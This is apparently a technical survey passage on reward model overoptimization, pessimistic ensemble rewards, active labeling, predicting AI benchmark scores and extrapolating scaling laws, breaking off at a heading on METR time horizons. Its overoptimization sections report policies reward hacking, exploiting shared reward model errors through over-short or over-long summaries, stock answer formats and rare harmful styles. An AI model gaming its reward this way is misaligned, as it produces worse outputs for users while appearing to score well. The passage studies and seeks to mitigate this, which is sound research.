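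"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n$ = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward reached at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping early, though the paper warns that this may depend on the training settings.

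Their formula also suggests that if developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels between $k$ equal stages, covering the same total distance, the gain rises by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where a single stage gives its largest gain, four stages would give about 2.4 times as much. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which they didn't test.

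These curves come from GPT-3-era models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the policy-training curve to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve predicted win rates with half the error of a quadratic, so overoptimization occurs with these methods too.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true quality is at most

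$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 10%.

They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.571 for growth proportional to $M$. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. They used best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples from the original model, and left human preferences and real policy training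 to future work.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses only samples from the original model to calculate the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit. PPO and two other common training methods fell well short, so they had a higher KL divergence than necessary for the reward they gained.

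### Deriving pessimism

One response to these problems is pessimism, which lowers an output's reward in proportion to its uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine an ensemble's rewards: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues later derived all three from a single formula.

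They replace the single reward for a response with a probability distribution $p(r)$, which could come from an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer. Then they imagine an adversary who may swap $p$ for a worse distribution $Q$ but pays for the change. The effective reward is the worst result the adversary can achieve:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ E_Q[r] + \beta\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

A large $\beta$ makes changes expensive. To solve this, define $Q^*(r)$ as $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1. The quantity in braces then equals

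$$\beta\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions match, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$. This leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the adversary can't change anything and $\tilde r$ becomes the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest possible reward, so for an ensemble $\tilde r$ becomes the minimum.

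Suppose output A has a reward of 2.0 ± 0.5 and output B has a reward of 2.6 ± 1.5, both measured against the same reference response so that arbitrary constants cancel. With $\beta$ = 1, A's effective reward is 2.0 − 0.125 = 1.88 and B's is 2.6 − 1.125 = 1.48, so A ranks higher even though B has the higher average. B would rank higher if $\beta$ were above 1.67.

The variance penalty can be far too harsh when $\beta$ is small. If eight members of a ten-member ensemble give a response a reward of 3 and the other two give it −1, the average is 2.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

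| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.02 |

At $\beta$ = 0.1, the variance penalty lowers the reward to eleven points below the lowest of the ensemble's ten scores, a value that no distribution over those scores could justify.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the weight on the KL penalty in policy training, so that developers have one less number to tune. That seems risky. Coste and colleagues found that subtracting 0.5 times the variance worked best for best-of-$n$, which corresponds to $\beta$ = 1. But a KL penalty weight of 0.01 worked well in their policy training, and setting $\beta$ to 0.01 would mean subtracting 50 times the variance. A small ensemble's variance is also noisy. With five members, B's penalty of 1.125 could easily have come out as 0.3 or 1.9.

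The derivation shows what to do against an adversary, but it doesn't show that pessimism maximises expected quality. If $p$ were correct, maximising the average reward would maximise expected quality. The reason for pessimism is that $p$ is often wrong about the responses that optimisation leads to, or that the harm from a bad response outweighs the benefit from a good one.

### What happened when researchers tried it

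Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

When best-of-$n$ sampling chose from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when some training labels were flipped. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting the variance of the scores from their average, prevented overoptimisation with or without flipped labels. Using the average alone did not prevent it when labels were flipped, because one member with a large enough error can still raise the average.

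In policy training, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to remove it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly limited the gold reward.

These results are encouraging, but the setup favors ensembles. The gold reward model produced the labels, and the only errors were random flips. Human labels may consistently reward the wrong things, which would give every ensemble member the same error.

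Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preferences for two of its three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the standard deviations of their accuracies were only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models built on different pretrained models scored the same 16 responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Policy training increased these differences.

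Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones, and ensembles built on separately pretrained models did best. But no ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. All the members of an ensemble scored these habits highly, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with enough members, an ensemble averages out independent, unbiased errors but not errors that the members share.

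Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward and leave the reward itself unchanged. This lets the policy move further towards responses whose rewards are more certain. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model.

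With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the average true reward was about the same for their method (0.34) and PPO (0.31). But the variance in true reward across policies was 0.012 with their method and 0.076 with PPO, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the original model was 5% with their method and 29% with PPO. In the other six combinations, that share ranged from 6% to 41% with their method and from 18% to 48% with PPO.

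The GPT-2 result is the most informative because a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. In the other six results, a language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the true reward was the midpoint of the range. The reward model therefore had no systematic errors for the policy to exploit.

Their method can also change the overall strength of the penalty. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as in their ordinary PPO. When they narrowed the scale from 100 points to 10, the method's advantage shrank. They attribute this to more similar variances across responses, but a weaker penalty would probably also shrink the advantage. Comparing the method with ordinary PPO at several fixed penalties would help separate these explanations.

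Pan and colleagues use conformal intervals to reduce the influence of uncertain rewards in GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation to get each response's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages it. Their method, UARM, estimates a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ from the width of each interval and uses

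$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance left in the group after subtracting the average noise variance.

In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8 and a long, repetitive one gets 20. The average of the four responses is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the repetitive answer and 1 for the other three, UARM would cut the repetitive answer's advantage to +0.40, but the good answer's would fall to −0.22. Training would discourage the good answer more than before, because the unreliable reward of 20 still counts fully towards the average. Giving uncertain rewards less weight in the average would help.

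On the half of UltraFeedback's test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the mean squared error was 0.383 for UARM and 0.403 for the best other method, compared with 1.481 on a randomly chosen half. The abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no trained policies and leaves testing them to future work.

### Low average error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a 2025 mathematical study with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. They ask when a reward model's low average error on its training distribution guarantees that a policy optimised against it achieves close to the best possible true return.

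If the training distribution covers every possible response, a small enough error does give this guarantee. But the error must be smaller when the rarest response is rarer, and a language model can write so many responses that the rarest must be extremely rare. For any fixed error, the guarantee fails if some bad policy mostly produces responses that the training data barely cover. Collecting different data may not help, because if there are 1,000 non-overlapping bad styles of answer, at least one must make up 0.1% or less of any training set.

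They show that a KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose one in a million of the original model's responses is in a rare, harmful style with a true reward of −10, but the reward model scores that style +10. It correctly scores all other responses 0, so its average error is only 0.00002. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight on the KL penalty. With $\beta$ = 1, the harmful style grows to 2% of responses, and with $\beta$ = 0.5 it grows to 99.8%. This matches Monteiro Paes and colleagues' finding that the loss from a wrong reward grows exponentially with both the size of the error and $1/\beta$.

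Lukas acknowledges that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that a reward model can have low average error and still lead to disastrous consequences, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. But it is easy to imagine harmful styles that nobody thought to label. One of the study's examples is a dangerous answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji.

### Heavy-tailed errors

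A KL penalty works much better against some error distributions than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward at a tiny KL divergence without being any better than the original model.

Suppose the chance that a reward model's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could produce responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave like the original model. Its average reward would rise by at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If the errors were instead above a million in 0.1% of cases, the average reward would rise by at least 1,000 and the KL divergence would fall to 0.03. If the reward model's errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average reward could rise by no more than about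 0.25 at a KL divergence of 0.03.

A real reward model can't give infinite scores, and the measured reward models seemed to have light tails. Still, the average size of the errors is weak evidence about the tails, and a test set of a few thousand responses will rarely contain an error that occurs once in a million responses.

Heavy tails are also a problem for pessimism. If very low rewards are not exponentially rare under $p$, the expectation in the exact formula is infinite, so the effective reward is minus infinity no matter how small the typical uncertainty is. Hahami and colleagues suggest basing the reward on low quantiles instead, for example by averaging the worst 10% of plausible values.

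### What accurate error bars could repair

In the example with odd responses, picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses gave an average quality of −1.0. If the reward model also outputs correct error bars, ±3 for odd responses and zero for ordinary ones, the variance penalty with $\beta$ = 1 lowers the score of every odd response by 4.5 points. The average quality of the selected response then rises to 3.4.

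If the error bars on odd responses are ±1, perhaps because the ensemble members share most of their error, the penalty is only 0.5 and the average quality is −0.8. Pessimism is then almost useless, even though the ensemble's error bars are wider for odd responses than for ordinary ones.

The same applies to the rare harmful style. At $\beta$ = 0.5, an error bar of ±5 would reduce its reward of 10 to an effective reward of −15, and the policy would avoid it. But good calibration on average, like low average error, doesn't show that the error bar is wide enough. The style makes up one response in a million, so if its error bars were wrong every time, coverage would change by only 0.0001 percentage points.

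Error bars can therefore reduce the harm from limited data if they are accurate for the responses that optimisation finds, but they can't correct labels that favour the wrong responses. If annotators reliably prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, more labels will make the reward model more certain while making its estimates of quality less accurate.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

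Developers can also use uncertainty to decide where new labels would help most. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that progress is slow when labels are chosen at random, but their theory doesn't cover choosing comparisons based on earlier answers.

Suppose a reward model has learned almost nothing about a feature that matters only in Welsh, so its error bar there is ±1. With the Bayesian last layer described earlier, a comparison between two responses that differ by 1 in this feature adds at most 0.25 units of evidence, and halving the error bar takes 3 units. We therefore need at least 12 labels if we choose Welsh pairs, but about 1,200 if we choose pairs at random and 1% of them are Welsh. The hundredfold reduction comes entirely from Welsh pairs being rare, and it applies only to the Welsh feature.

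Labeling the most uncertain responses can waste labels, though. If the earlier example also had an output C with a reward of −4.0 ± 3.0, C would be the most uncertain of the three. But if the errors are independent, C would have only a 2% chance of being better than B, while A has a 35% chance. Comparing A with B is therefore much more likely to change which output we use.

*Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) presents a method that, like the knowledge gradient, favours questions that help with the final choice, in this case of a policy. In simulated driving and robot control, the method needed significantly fewer questions than earlier ones. Those tasks have far fewer possible behaviours than a chatbot, so the saving may not be the same size for chatbots.

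Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that using uncertainty estimates to choose comparisons let language models reach a given quality with far fewer labels, which came from a simulated annotator. Their best method drew two plausible reward functions at random and asked the annotator to compare the top-ranked response from each. This concentrates labels on responses that might turn out to be the best.

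Pessimism can make such labels harder to collect. A policy that avoids uncertain responses rarely generates them, so annotators who label only its outputs get few chances to judge them. One solution is to reverse the sign of the penalty when choosing what to label. With $\beta$ = 1, that gives A a value of 2.13 and B a value of 3.73, so B goes to the annotators even though the pessimistic rule would show A to users. If the new labels cut B's error bar to ±0.5 and leave its average at 2.6, its pessimistic reward rises from 1.48 to 2.48, and the pessimistic rule then shows B to users.

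## Predicting performance on tasks that have not been run

Nobody can test an AI system on every task it might face, so evaluators have to choose which tasks to measure and predict performance on the rest. An average score is a poor basis for these predictions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) points out that this doesn't tell us the model's chance of solving a particular AIME problem, even if we know that the problem is very easy or very hard. Evaluators can make better predictions using results on tasks with similar meanings, the abilities a task requires, or other systems' results.

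### A map of capabilities

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) introduced ACE, which estimates a system's scores on capabilities that have not been tested. The language model o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as polynomial factorisation, and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them. A text encoder turned each capability's name, area and description into 512 numbers, which t-SNE reduced to a position on a two-dimensional map. A Gaussian process (GP) predicts the system's score at any position from its scores at the positions already tested.

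One rule for choosing the next capability to test picks the one with the highest posterior variance. Another picks the one whose test would most reduce the average variance across all untested capabilities. Suppose one untested capability has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, while ten others each have a variance of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other nine. Ignoring noise, the first rule tests the uncorrelated capability and removes 1 from the total variance, while the second tests one of the ten and removes about 7.5.

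For each rule, the GP started with o3-mini's scores on two random capabilities, and the rule selected more from half of the 78. On the other half, prediction error fell similarly under both rules, but the GP's average standard deviation fell faster under the average-variance rule. This is expected, because that rule selects tests to reduce this kind of quantity. Afkanpour and colleagues don't report coverage, so we don't know whether the error bars were the right width.

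The GP can predict untested capabilities only if performance varies smoothly with meaning. The paper's scores give some reason to doubt this. Within algebra, o3-mini scored 0.97 on abstract algebra and 0.50 on exponential and logarithmic equations. With around 109 tasks per capability, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.05, so chance can't explain the gap. A short length scale would let the GP fit both scores, but then neither would help much in predicting performance on other parts of algebra.

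A bigger problem is that one description can cover both easy and hard tasks. OpenAI's o1 scored 1.00 on algebra problems from the MATH data set and 0.84 on algebra problems that o4-mini had written. On number theory, it scored 1.00 and 0.80. Two sets of problems with the same description have the same position on the map, so the GP must predict the same score for both. Wrong answer keys probably explain little of the difference in o1's scores. When the researchers checked 180 generated tasks by hand, only 1 of the 159 that had passed automatic verification had a wrong solution.

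Reducing 512 dimensions to two also distorts distances. In 512 dimensions, as many as 513 points can all be the same distance apart, but in two dimensions only three can. If the 78 capabilities were all about equally different, any two-dimensional map would have to put some pairs much closer together than others. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together and doesn't preserve longer distances, so the distance between two clusters may be a poor measure of how different they are. The GP still treats that distance as accurate when it calculates how strongly two scores are correlated.

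Afkanpour and colleagues also made the map with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the points vary most. PCA never increases the distance between two points, but it gives two capabilities the same position if they differ only in the discarded directions. They reduced the number of dimensions because Gaussian processes are hard to fit in 512 dimensions, though a longer length scale might have made the reduction unnecessary.

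### Abilities and demands

Item-response theory, which comes from human testing, gives difficulty its own term:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. If $a = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, the system has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

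Evaluators normally estimate the abilities of systems and the difficulty of questions together, from a table of which systems answered which questions correctly. This method cannot estimate the difficulty of a question that no system has tried. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, add that the estimates are relative to the systems and questions in the table, so they can change whenever someone adds a new system.

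Their alternative, a measurement layout, derives a task's difficulty from its description. For example, a task might require an agent to see a small reward and then reach it from far away. The layout is a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probability distributions, that connects these demands to the agent's abilities. It compares the agent's vision with the reward's size and its navigation ability with the reward's distance, converts each difference into a probability with a sigmoid, and multiplies the two probabilities. We can infer a single agent's abilities from its own successes and failures, then use them to predict its chance of success on a new task.

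Burden and colleagues tested this on 68 agents from a competition to find rewards in a simulated arena. They held out a random fifth of the 69 tasks and repeated the split 15 times. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layout had a better Brier score than always predicting the agent's average success rate. The held-out tasks were of the same kind as the others, so the predictions were mostly interpolation.

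They also built a layout for object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. One team created 30 simulated agents, and another team inferred their abilities without knowing how the agents worked. The inferred descriptions were correct for about 75% of the agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in object permanence was 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the layout, but 0.28 for all 30. One agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so the agent's failures in other tasks lowered the estimates of its object permanence and its ability to handle platforms. Those incorrect estimates would affect predictions for every new task.

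Describing demands by hand takes expert knowledge, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate the demands of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They then trained predictors of whether each of 15 language models would answer correctly. Predictors that used the demand ratings were more accurate than those based on text embeddings or fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the abilities a task requires predict performance better than its similarity in meaning to other tasks. However, the embeddings in this study represented single questions, while ACE's represent whole capabilities.

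### When a strength cannot make up for a weakness

A task that requires several abilities also needs a rule for combining them. Call the system's ability minus the task's demand the margin, $m_k$ for ability $k$. A compensatory rule averages the margins, so strong reasoning can make up for weak memory. Under a bottleneck rule, only the smallest margin matters. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula that covers both:

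$$z = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of abilities the task requires, and the chance of success is $\sigma(z)$, leaving out a constant that shifts every task equally. As $\tau$ approaches 0, $z$ approaches the average margin, and as $\tau$ grows very large, $z$ approaches the smallest margin.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Demands of 0 don't count, so the margins (ability minus demand) are −2 and 3. Averaging the margins gives the system a 62% chance of success. Setting $\tau$ = 1 gives 21%, which fits their prediction that the system will fail. If the two nonzero demands were 1.5 and 3.5, both margins would be 0.5 and both rules would give 62%.

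Tasks with equal margins therefore can't show which rule is right. The rules make different predictions when a new task combines a demand the system easily meets with one it doesn't, and such combinations may be rare in the tests. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions on 18 capabilities, then dropped two capabilities because the ratings disagreed. Questions that were demanding in one respect tended to be demanding in others, and the researchers reduced the remaining 16 capabilities to 8 by merging those whose demands rose and fell together. If a job requires a lot of one capability and little of another that was merged with it, an estimate of the merged capability could be badly misleading.

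They chose $\tau$ = 1 after simulating 20 agents with known abilities and trying to recover those abilities from the agents' answers. The average correlation between true and recovered abilities was 0.79 with averaging and 0.84 with $\tau$ = 1. But each simulation used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers. They acknowledge that the correlations therefore show how easy abilities are to recover under each rule, not which rule real tasks follow.

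They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems and asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable for all 18 work activities. But the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. The results can help a company decide which system to try first, but they don't give the probability that it will do the work successfully.

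### Borrowing from other systems' results

Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so we can also predict a missing score without describing the task at all. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 AI systems on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. For percentage scores, their method, BenchPress, predicts

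$$\text{log-odds} = \text{overall level} + \text{system's offset} + \text{benchmark's offset} + u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$$

after putting all the benchmarks on a common scale. The two numbers $u$ describe the system's particular strengths, and the two numbers $v$ describe how much the benchmark rewards them. When they hid half of each system's scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points.

In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 systems using only the results of earlier systems and a few of each new system's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. However, these medians include the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a system has 30 published scores and ten are known, a third of the errors are zero, and the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20.

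*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes filling in missing scores from estimating a score with a small number of new answers. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, do the latter with one line of arithmetic. If a system has answered $n$ questions from the new benchmark and got $s$ of them right, its predicted success rate on the rest is

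$$\hat p = \frac{2m+s}{2+n}$$

where $m$ is a success rate borrowed from public results on other benchmarks. This is the mean of a Beta distribution in which the borrowed rate counts as much as two answers. If $m$ is 0.6 and the system gets three of its first seven answers right, the prediction is 47%.

They entered the method in a competition that scores predictions after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers. Its weighted average Brier score was 0.188, 24.6% lower than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The borrowed rates probably contributed little to this improvement. On 79 public system-benchmark pairs, the score was 0.2003 with the borrowed rates and 0.1996 with $m$ fixed at 0.5. Before the first answer, the borrowed rates did slightly worse than always predicting 50%. The improvement came from the system's own answers, so it is evidence that a little testing helps a lot, but it doesn't show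 that we can predict performance without testing.

The average calibration error on those pairs fell from 0.24 with no answers to 0.06 with 31 answers. But the method gives every question on a benchmark the same probability, so like the climatological forecaster it can be calibrated without being sharp. Ergun and colleagues didn't test the coverage of the method's intervals.

A language model can supply a better starting point. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate a named system's accuracy after reading a few sample questions. Its estimates were about as accurate as those made from four of the system's own graded answers on one set of benchmarks and eight on another. The 90% interval for the four was 0 to 10. On benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, and without sample questions, its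 estimates ranked only 2 percentage points more pairs of systems correctly than the systems' release dates did, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the advantage may therefore depend on what people had already written about the systems and benchmarks.

All these methods except simple counting assume that patterns among earlier results also hold for the new system or benchmark. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) proposes the weaker assumption that a system which does better across a whole set of benchmarks also tends to do better on a new task. This can narrow the choice of system, but it doesn't predict a score.

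*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests methods that estimate a system's full benchmark score from its answers to 10% of the questions. When the methods had learned from weaker systems and had to predict the scores of the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions.

### Tasks harder than any tested

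Suppose a system has passed all 50 of our hardest tasks of some kind, which have a demand of 3, and we want to predict its success on tasks with a demand of 5. The first assumption to fail is that tasks with similar meanings get similar scores. If the harder tasks have the same description as the easier ones, ACE's map puts them in the same place, and the GP predicts a score near 100% with a narrow error bar.

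A model that includes task demands at least predicts that success will fall as demands rise. Passing 50 out of 50 tasks at level 3 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. If each level lowers the log-odds of success by 1, the success rate at level 5 could be anywhere from 69% to 100%; if each level lowers them by 2, it could be as low as 23%. Prunty and colleagues fixed the slope at 1 because one system's results can't determine the slope separately from the scale of its abilities. None of their merged demands reached level 5 on any question, so their data couldn't test the slope there either. Zhou and colleagues group all demands of 5 or more into a single level, which hides further increases in difficulty.

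BenchPress can predict performance on the harder tasks if other systems have already tried them, because those systems' scores show how hard the tasks are. If none have, BenchPress has no offset for the benchmark. Ergun and colleagues' method would at first predict just as badly as the GP, but would recover quickly once someone ran a few of the tasks. If the borrowed success rate is 90%, seven failures in a row lower the prediction to 20%, and 31 lower it to 5%.

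## Forecasting capability beyond the measured range

A few test results can quickly correct a bad prediction about an existing system, but a system that doesn't exist yet can't be tested. Forecasters have to extend a trend from earlier systems instead, usually in how capability changes with training compute or release date.

### How a power law's uncertainty grows

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Within a family of models trained in the same way, loss often falls as a power law in training compute $C$:

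$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the floor that the loss approaches, $A$ sets the scale, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the excess above the floor shrinks. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss follows a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that uncertainty about this slope makes a forecast more uncertain as its logarithmic distance from the pilot runs, the small models used for the fit, increases.

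Suppose pilot runs centred on $10^{19}$ operations give an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.15 ± 0.01. The uncertainty in the exponent alone adds an error of about 2% to the predicted excess loss at $10^{20}$ operations and 12% at $10^{24}$. It has a much larger effect on the estimated compute needed to reach a target loss. Halving the excess loss takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute, which is about 100 times for an exponent of 0.15, 76 times for 0.16 and 141 times for 0.14. Halving it three times takes between 440,000 and 2.8 million times as much.

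Those figures are based on an assumed floor. The table shows three curves that all pass through pilot losses of 3.50 at $10^{18}$ operations and 2.75 at $10^{20}$.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Fitted loss at $10^{19}$ | Forecast at $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.12 | 3.07 | 2.06 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 3.06 | 2.19 |
| 2.2 | 0.19 | 3.05 | 2.30 |

The curves differ by less than 0.03 at the middle pilot run and by 0.24 at $10^{24}$. An interval calculated with the floor held fixed doesn't account for this difference, or for changes in training methods or data, which Zhao and Ren note can change the curve itself.

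### Learning the shape from other curves

Scaling curves don't always follow a single power law. Some start flat and then drop, and some rise for a while before falling again. If the pilot losses are flat, the curve may have reached its floor or may be about to drop.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, built these possibilities into a prior. They generated artificial curves with one to four segments, some with a rising segment in the middle, and trained a neural network to read the first part of a curve and output a probability distribution for the rest. Like a GP's kernel, the artificial curves determine which continuations count as plausible. On real scaling curves, the network made more accurate predictions than standard formulas. It also had better error bars than Bayesian versions of those formulas and than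 similar networks that weren't designed for scaling curves. Its advantage was clearest with few observations.

Lee and colleagues chose the training examples so that a falling curve never changes course after the last observation. They argue that such changes are too hard to predict and that allowing for them would make the error bars too wide. This is a reasonable way to get useful forecasts, but the error bars leave out the possibility of such a change. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of one has to account for that separately.

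Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, use a Gaussian process (GP) to share information between models of different sizes. Their largest data set has 30 training curves, from small language models with five widths and six depths. The GP combines an average curve shared by all the models, each model's departure from that average, and hidden variables that describe how similar the widths are. It can therefore predict the whole curve of a model that nobody has trained. The researchers then fit a power law to the lowest loss at each amount of compute, using both real and predicted curves, and average the results of repeated runs.

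Their GP predicted missing curves better than the rival methods, which included a hierarchical GP that clusters similar models. When they used the GP's uncertainty to choose which models to train next, the estimated power law also came close to the one from all the curves. But they estimated this law only between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, and always assumed it was a straight line on logarithmic axes. The spread between runs measures uncertainty about the line's position and slope, but not about whether it stays straight up to $10^{24}$ operations.

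### From compute to benchmark scores

Users care about what a system can do, and loss measures that only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues forecast benchmark scores directly by fitting a sigmoid curve that 98% of models should score at or below. The table compares the sigmoid with three other types of curve, both on models from the period used for the fit and on models from the next period. It shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of models actually at or below each curve and the intended 98%, over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods.

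| Curve | Same period | Next period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant that ignores compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Monotone spline | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The separate constants fitted the first period best but got worse in the next one, which suggests overfitting. The sigmoid's lead over the spline is small, and the two practically tied on a proper scoring rule. The sigmoid is still a good default because it is simpler than the spline and did no worse.

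Coverage can exceed its 98% target by at most 2 points, so an average error of 2.2 points means that in some cases more than 4% of new models scored above the curve. The main misses were on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction following, while the other four benchmarks stayed fairly stable.

The test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so the 2.2 points measure how accurate the curve stayed over time, not how accurate it would be for a model with ten times more compute than any before it.

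Their data do support one assumption behind the sigmoid, that scores rise with compute. Among models with only initial training, those with more compute sometimes scored lower, but after further training, the best scores at each level of compute rose much more consistently. The assumption is therefore safer for the best score developers can achieve with a given amount of compute than for the score of any particular model.

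### How METR fits a time horizon

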